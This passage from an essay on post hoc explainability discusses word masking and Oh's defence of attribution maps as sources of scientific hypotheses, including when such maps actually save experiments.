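This fixes the strange input, but the user still has to decide whether to remove words one at a time or together. In the review that contained both "superb" and "wonderful", masking either word alone would leave the rating at 10, even for a model that handles masks perfectly.

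### Maps as sources of hypotheses

Some defenders of post hoc methods expect less of them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the thing it models. A biologist with a network trained on tissue images may care only about the disease. An attribution can suggest which features of the tissue to examine, and the biologist then has to test that suggestion by experiment.

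This defence draws on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a dependable process can justify a belief, much as people can rely on a thermometer they don't understand. Oh adds that an opaque model can give real understanding if enough evidence connects it to the world, but that evidence has to come from outside the explanation.

If an experiment confirms the biologist's idea, the finding stands even if the map misrepresented the network or the network was wrong about the disease. Suggesting hypotheses to test is therefore the most secure use of attribution, because it never relies on the scores as proof. Researchers found the copyright tag on the horse photographs this way, although their hypothesis was about the model.

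The maps must still lead to better ideas than people would have had without them. Suppose that one in ten features highlighted by a map matters, compared with one in fifty picked by an expert. The map then reduces the average number of experiments per discovery from 50 to 10, which could save years of work. If the rates are the same, the map saves no experiments. An edge detector would be a good comparison here too, because it also highlights plausible structures but uses no information about the disease.

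Oh limits the defence to predictive models in science, where testing a suggestion is part of the job. The defence is much weaker for explanations given to rejected applicants or patients, who usually receive them as the final answer, and nobody tests them afterwards.
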